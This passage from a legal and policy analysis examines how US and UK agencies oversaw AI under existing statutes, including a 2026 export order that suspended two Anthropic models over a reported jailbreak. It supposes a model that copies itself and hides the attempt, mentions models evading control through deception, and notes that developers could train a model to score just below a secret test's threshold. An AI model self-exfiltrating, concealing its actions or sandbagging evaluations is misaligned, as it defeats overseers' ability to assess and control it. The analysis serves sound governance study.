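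In June 2024, the Center and a partner organization, Governing for Impact, published a survey of selected agencies with more than 80 recommendations for using existing authority. Several follow naturally from statutes already in use. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) suggest that credit agencies could have to disclose how AI contributed to a score, and that the government could set conditions for its contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers. Other recommendations are much bolder, such as designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "financial market utilities" under the Dodd-Frank Act, which would put them under Federal Reserve supervision.

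The survey makes a convincing case that agencies had neglected useful powers. It is a less reliable guide to what they could have defended in court, because it did not assess the litigation risk of each proposal. It was also published just before *Loper Bright*. A contractor rule has a long line of precedents, but regulating a cloud company as part of the payments system is the kind of new reading of an old statute that invites a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The survey itself said that existing powers would not be enough and that Congress would have to legislate.

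One proposal briefly became policy. Klarman and Conner had wanted the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs background checks, to cover companies that monitor workers. The CFPB issued guidance to similar effect in October 2024, but withdrew it in May 2025 along with 66 other documents.

After the administration changed in January 2025, whether these efforts survived depended mainly on their legal form. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day in office. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on AI in hiring within about a week, and in April the president told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unintended discriminatory effects. But lenders must still give rejected applicants reasons, because Congress put that duty in the statute. The FDA still reviews medical devices. NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order, though in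 June 2025 it gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI but kept some of their safeguards for high-impact uses.

### Britain's experiment

In the United States, reliance on old law was mostly what remained when Congress did nothing. Britain chose it as a policy. A government white paper of March 2023 rejected a new AI regulator and a general AI law, and asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

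1. safety, security and robustness
2. appropriate transparency and explainability
3. fairness
4. accountability and governance
5. contestability and redress

The principles had no legal force. Ministers considered requiring regulators to "have due regard" to them but decided to see first whether that was necessary. In February 2024 they asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April and offered £10 million to build expertise.

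About a dozen regulators did so, a much better response than M-21-06 got. Those with strong powers and a well-defined industry had fairly concrete plans. The Financial Conduct Authority matched its existing rules to each principle and saw no need for a separate AI rulebook. The medicines regulator planned to move many AI products out of the lowest-risk category of medical device, where makers can certify their own products. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which covers discrimination throughout the economy, had the widest field and the least money to cover it, and warned that its budget limited what it could take on.

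The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI, had predicted much of this in July 2023. It found that large parts of the economy, including recruitment and policing, had either no regulator or only a patchwork of regulators to apply the principles. The law firm AWO, working for the Institute, tested the existing protections on hypothetical cases and found that people often couldn't discover that an AI system had affected them, and that those who did might have no affordable way to complain. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient compared with the resources of the companies concerned, and asked the government to review the gaps in regulators' powers.

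In February 2024, the UK government acknowledged that regulating AI by sector could miss risks from highly capable general-purpose models, and that the law might place responsibility on companies using a model when only its developer could fix the problem. It expected binding rules to be necessary eventually. The Labour government elected that July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later Parliament has not passed such a law. The AI Security Institute, which tests these models for the government, relies on developers' cooperation.

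Even a recent statute may only partly cover a new product. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, power over services where users share content, search services and pornography providers. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. Ofcom could investigate X because users shared the images there, but it said the Act did not let it investigate the making of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The next month the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. It promised this legislation soon after the gap made headlines, but the gap that ministers had identified in 2024 remained open.

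Britain's experience suggests that direction from central government can get regulators to review their powers and say publicly how they will use them, but it can't give them a power that none of them has.

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and its definition of high risk included general-purpose models. It dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding. Existing consumer, privacy and product laws still apply to companies that sell or use AI in Australia, but the guardrails would also have imposed testing duties on companies that develop models.

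### Why the model's developer is harder to reach

These laws impose duties based on a purpose or a relationship, and a general-purpose model has neither until someone puts it to use. The clinic app became a device when its maker offered it for diagnosis. The lender, not the company that supplied the scoring model, must explain a refusal to the applicant. Since the Rytr reversal, the FTC expects evidence that a toolmaker knew its customers were deceiving people, unless the tool is inherently deceptive or the toolmaker wrote the falsehood itself.

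Regulators can apply recall law quite easily to the software of Waymo, the robotaxi company, because the same firm develops the driving system and operates the cars. Applying the law is harder when one company trains the model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product.

There are good reasons to put the main burden on the company that sells the product. It knows who will use the product and for what, which matters because a model that summarizes notes well may still make dangerous errors when calculating doses. The FDA's 2026 paper follows this reasoning. According to Innolitics, it would have the agency test the finished device rather than "the foundation model standing alone". Otherwise the agency would have to evaluate a model for every possible medical use.

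But the seller can answer only for what it can find out. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that medical groups want the FDA to make technology companies answer for their tools, since the makers are best placed to evaluate them. A device maker could say the same about the developer of the model inside its device, which may change the model without warning. The FDA has proposed a confidential file in which the developer would describe the model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and its plans for announcing updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency's paper recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". If a developer doesn't file, the device maker will know only what its contract entitles it to ask.

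## Emergency and export laws aimed at AI developers, 2023 to 2025

Sector regulators' authority over AI mostly covers companies that sell products for a particular use. To oversee the developers of general-purpose models, the federal government turned to laws that apply to national defence needs, transactions with foreigners, or exports. Between 2023 and early 2025, the Commerce Department tried all three kinds of law through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to the military.

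### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President steer industry toward military needs. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department, which exercises this power for the President, had used it mainly for one-off surveys of particular industries.

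President Biden put the Defense Production Act to a new use in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directs Commerce to require continuing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. In the order's three examples, a model might help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is one way that loss of control could begin.

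A developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from attack. It had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests (attempts to make a model misbehave), including any tests of whether the model could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity.

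Commerce sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone in the United States who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months would have to notify BIS each quarter, then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS would keep the answers confidential. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to require about 5,000 hours of work a year from them in total.

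Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the revocation to 20 January 2025.

### What a compute threshold measures

The 10^26 threshold refers to the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Engineers estimate this total for a typical language model as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The smallest cluster that companies had to report under the order could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. It would pass 10^26 in less than twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent.

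A developer can calculate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The threshold also excludes universities and small companies, which can't afford training on that scale. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule mainly concerned future models.

But the threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not how capable the model is. The online reference Longterm Wiki estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, its flagship model released in August 2025. If that is right, training one of the most capable models of its time took less than a third of the reportable amount. Developers can also improve a model with better data or training methods, or by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses computing power only after training. GPT-5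 would have exceeded the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which is ten times lower.

As a partial remedy, the American proposal also required any company with a large enough cluster to notify BIS, which could then ask about the company's models whatever their size. The order also told Commerce to update the thresholds as the technology changed, but the 2024 proposal kept the 10^26 figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to relying on computing thresholds at all (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Like APHIS's plant-pest trigger, a compute threshold is easy to check but can become outdated.

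### An industrial survey as a safety measure

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists argued that Biden had misused the 1950 Act, partly because it "is about production… not restriction". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, calls the critics' legal arguments dubious but agrees that this was an unusually aggressive use of the power in peacetime. Earlier industry surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas the AI reports would continue indefinitely. Commerce had last studied the American AI industry in 1994. Even the older surveys drew criticism from President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

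Commerce argued in its 2024 proposal that the safety of AI models is part of the country's industrial capacity. Military manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, sensors and software that detects cyberattacks. The armed forces can't use an unpredictable model where an error could kill someone, and they can't rely at all on a model that an enemy can manipulate. Adversaries might also use AI models to develop weapons, so the defence industry needs to know what the models can do. On this view, a failed safety test is relevant to a survey of industrial capacity, just as a jet engine's failure rate is.

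This is a good justification for asking the questions. The statute expressly covers "reports" and lets the President judge what is "necessary or appropriate", and wording of that kind still gives the executive branch some latitude after *Loper Bright*. The justification is less convincing for requiring reports indefinitely on every general-purpose model, regardless of military interest.

The critics' point about restriction was weak because the reporting duty restricted almost nothing. Developers had to disclose test results but did not have to run a particular test, reach a particular score or delay a release after a bad result. The objection would have been much stronger if Commerce had used section 705 to impose a safety standard.

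### Identity checks for cloud customers

In the same executive order, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court later held does not authorize tariffs. He relied on the power it gives presidents to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving foreigners, and on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

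In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that American cloud companies check their customers' identities, much as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal responded to a concern that foreigners could rent computing power they couldn't easily buy. A hostile group could use an American company's servers to train a model for cyberattacks, and a Chinese company could use advanced chips that export controls prevented it from importing.

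Under the proposal, cloud companies would collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, but would have to verify only foreign customers. If the customer was a business, they would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of it. They would report any foreign customer who was training a large model that could assist cyberattacks, and Commerce could restrict or ban the accounts of foreigners who repeatedly misused American servers. Some commenters on an earlier notice expected skilled attackers to get around the checks and honest customers to move to foreign providers. The proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies.

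Under this proposal, a French company that rented American servers for a large training run could appear in a report to Commerce, but an American company training the same model on the same servers would not. The distinction makes sense in a law about foreign threats, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed. Trump had revoked Biden's order, which removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. But the rule's identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended.

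Commerce returned to the problem in November 2026, using export controls instead of emergency powers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), using advanced chips in a data centre now requires a licence if the data centre provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to evade limits on chip shipments. The rule controls who benefits from the chips but does not require safety tests for the models that customers train on them.

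### Model weights as a controlled export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and can require a licence to send them abroad. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the framework concerned chips, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security also added to the list the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers do not publish them. Customers who use a chatbot do not receive its weights, but anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

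Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that the control excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also excluded closed models that were weaker than the best open ones, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. Each time a developer published a stronger open model, more closed models could therefore fall outside the control. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights to any country not under an arms embargo. The framework also set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

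The government had practical and legal reasons not to restrict open models. A licence requirement can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* also cites the First Amendment, under which courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. The government might have a better argument for restricting model weights, since they are computer instructions that no human can read, but the law is unsettled.

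Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the new rule. Two days before that date, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive," and that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore it. An agency can't repeal a regulation by press release, though many took the announcement to be the end of the rule. A year later, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned that exporters could still be at risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

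Commerce sent a partial repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). It did not formally repeal the rule until late that year (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). By then, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce had restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter, probably without relying on the 2025 listing.

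### One alarming test, three rules

Suppose all three of Commerce's measures are in force, and an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in its own data centre in Texas. Its testers find that the model tries to copy itself to other computers and hides the attempt.

The reporting rule requires the company to give BIS the test result when BIS asks its quarterly questions, and to answer any request for clarification within seven days. The cloud rule does not apply because no foreign customer is involved. The export rule applies only if the company wants to send the weights abroad, and even then the exception for American companies may cover the transfer.

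Without the report, the government might learn of the problem only after an accident. With it, officials could warn other agencies or ask Congress for new powers. But none of the three measures would let them order the company to fix the model, pause its training or stop using it internally. Refusing an export license would keep the weights in the country, but it would not make the model safer in Texas.

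### What the Institute for Law & AI found

Bullock and colleagues looked beyond these three measures. They asked whether existing statutes could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced chips, the creation of frontier models and their release. Their short answer was "no". They nevertheless examined more than a dozen authorities, including some long shots, and ranked them by how useful they were likely to be. These were the five most promising:

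| Authority | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training; perhaps steering chips to developers that meet safety conditions | Continuous peacetime reporting is unusual, and no president has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War |
| Export controls | Licences for sending chips, software or weights abroad | Published software is generally exempt, and the First Amendment may protect some code |
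| Emergency economic powers | Safety conditions on sales to or by foreigners | Requires a foreign threat and a foreign party; exempts "informational materials" |
| Conditions on federal funding | Safety practices for contractors and grant recipients | A company can turn down the money |
| FTC consumer protection law | Cases against careless developers; compulsory industry studies | Poorly suited to national security risks such as weapons development |

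Export controls can take effect unusually fast. In August 2022, BIS restricted the chipmaker Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately, by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. A public rule would have taken much longer.

The statutes lower on the list fit AI as poorly as the law fit the engineered salmon. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids during a war or national emergency. In theory, those devices might include a data centre. No president has used the provision, and Bullock and colleagues thought a president was unlikely to use it for AI.

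The President could try to use the Defense Production Act to deny chips to developers that failed to meet safety conditions, or to order them to work on something else. This is the boldest suggestion near the top of the list, and it would be risky in court. The Act's language on allocating materials is broad, but the government would be using a law meant to increase production to restrict it. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would probably want much clearer language from Congress. Bullock and colleagues called the proposal unprecedented and unlikely, and they did not estimate how any of the proposals would fare in litigation.

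Another part of the same Act looks easier to defend. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects anyone carrying out such an agreement from antitrust suits. Developers could use it to share safety research or agree on a slower pace of training, but an agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join.

Combining the authorities would not solve the problem either, because each depends on something a developer may be able to avoid, such as a federal contract, a foreign customer or a sale to consumers. Bullock and colleagues concluded that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

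## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration tried two ways of overseeing the most capable AI models without a new statute. On 2 June President Trump invited developers to let the government examine their models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which then withdrew two models it had launched that week.

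### A classified threshold for hacking ability

Trump's invitation, Executive Order 14409, concerns models that can find and exploit software flaws. Such a model can help attackers break into a bank or a hospital, or help defenders repair the flaws first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to build a classified test of this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

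A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. A clause in the order prevents agencies from treating this part of it as authority for a mandatory licence.

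Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA must build its test whether or not they cooperate, but the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and nobody outside checks for mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Keeping the test secret has some purpose, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Liu proposes keeping it secret but having government-funded research centres that already do classified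 work check the assessments, and having NIST publish the criteria for partners.

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order does not provide for public reports of incidents. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that tended to evade its developer's control would be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

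### Two accounts of a jailbreak

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), he ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer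 and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government's version of events comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarizes it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. On this account, the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being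 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

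Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could check it, whereas Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence. The comparison doesn't settle whether someone could have developed the technique further and unlocked something worse. Anthropic believed the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had before and after the episode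 and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, but if Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, it's unclear who in the government found one.

### Release by letter

Lutnick relaxed the order in two further letters, and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore it to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

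On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, another Reuters report, the company had promised in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

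OpenAI faced milder pressure of the same kind. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and described its decision as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but said this was not how it preferred to release models. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July after technical testing and talks with officials.

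A White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official was right that the executive order didn't require permission. But according to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored the voluntary path. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest products in an evening, so it had good reason to comply even if the request was called voluntary.

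### The two legal grounds

BIS had sent "is informed" letters before, mostly to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Such letters often come before a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident.

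Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. The section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency review, with public notice and a chance to comment. Fable 5 was an emerging technology in the ordinary sense, but Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place.

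The second provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, requires no such process. Under it, BIS can require a licence for any item covered by the export regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about this risk, but found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

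Commerce could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries would achieve little, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account from Canada. That is a reasonable point about evasion, but it also applies to Americans' accounts, which the officer could use too and which the letter did not restrict.

Both provisions also apply only if export law covers the model. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify which controlled items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed for. He could hardly rely on the Biden administration's listing for model weights, because Commerce had disowned that rule in 2025.

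### Weights, outputs and access

Even if the model is controlled technology, the licence requirement applies only when someone exports it. Sending an item abroad is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country and calls a *deemed export*. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, the outputs and access to the running model.

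The weights fit export law best because anyone who has them has the technology itself. If Anthropic let a French engineer in San Francisco copy them, that would probably be a deemed export. But the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would have left the public service running and affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and would eventually make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

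A model's outputs reach the customer. If Fable 5 explained how to build a hacking tool that the export regulations cover, the explanation itself could count as controlled technology, and showing it to a foreigner would clearly release it. This theory is promising because it would treat a dangerous answer like a dangerous blueprint. But it supports a control only on certain answers, and most people weren't asking Fable 5 for those. To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than any category of output.

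Customers lost access to the models, and Commerce's case is weakest on access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that a user sends the model a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that customers who use software over the internet, without receiving technology or source code, are not receiving an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions, which are still on BIS's website. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

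The government's best reply is based on *distillation*, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The competitor can copy some of the model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Commerce could argue that if enough access lets a rival reproduce the technology, then giving access is a way of releasing it.

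The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can barely follow. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from object code, though slowly and imperfectly. If that possibility doesn't make handing over object code a release, it's difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question one. Distillation also requires many questions, so it's a better reason to limit mass querying than to cut off a person who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

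Congress has also treated remote access as a gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. If BIS already had that power, the bill would be largely unnecessary. Courts don't always give unfinished bills much weight, because legislators sometimes write them just to remove doubt. But the Supreme Court counted failed bills as evidence against the FDA's claim of authority in the tobacco case and the EPA's in *West Virginia*, and here BIS's own published opinions also support the reading that it lacks the power.

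Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He was comparing the framework with an earlier action against Anthropic that he thought legally dubious, and he already doubted that remote use counted as an export. The published letter supports his doubt more than his praise, because it applied to the models as a whole without explaining why using one was a release.

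Anthropic's defence would have been difficult on some points. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the company could use an exception for software that is already widely available. This is hard to reconcile with its better argument, because a company that never hands its model to anyone can't easily claim to have published it. The government could also have relied on IEEPA, which the Treasury has already used to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia, though the exemption for "informational materials" would have been an obstacle.

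### No ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued over the export order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive and arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

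Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger generally can't argue that an agency acted without good reasons. It has to show that the agency exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, which made Legion's arguments about statutory power more important. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge has therefore decided whether using an AI model over the internet can be an export, and BIS can make that claim again in its next letter.

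On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process, whether other available models had the same capability, what evidence Anthropic had received, and what the company would have to do to regain permission.

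At the July hearing, Kessler answered the point about process by saying that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. His answer is a fair account of how BIS uses such letters, and it may be enough for the military-intelligence provision. But it doesn't address the other provision, under which the interagency review comes earlier, when the government decides that something is an emerging technology.

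At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. When a Republican asked about rulemaking, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

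### The Pentagon's earlier exclusion

Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the two were already in court. In February and March the administration had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The administration also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

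The designation relied on two procurement statutes meant to keep compromised products out of government systems, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in August (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She called the government's evidence "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under the other statute, holding that weighing the risks of a new technology was the war secretary's job. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

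### The order against the five questions

The export order applied according to a customer's nationality, which is a poor guide to danger. An American criminal could have used Fable 5 without a licence, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped Anthropic test the safeguards before launch, would have needed one. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone only because it could not tell which customers were American. If the company had checked passports at sign-up, Fable 5 would have stayed available to Americans with the alleged flaw still in it.

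The order bound only Anthropic. It at least reached the one company that could repair the safeguards, whereas sector regulators often can't reach the company that trained a model. But according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic was right that those models could do the same things, an attacker could just switch to one of them.

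The order worked faster than nearly any other instrument that agencies have tried on AI. Anthropic's models were offline within hours, before anyone had reported an attack that used the jailbreak. By comparison, California's motor vehicle department took three weeks to pull Cruise's driverless cars off the road after a woman was badly hurt. If Sacks was right about the flaw's severity, the order's speed could have prevented real damage. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it objected that this block came without a statutory process or clear technical grounds.

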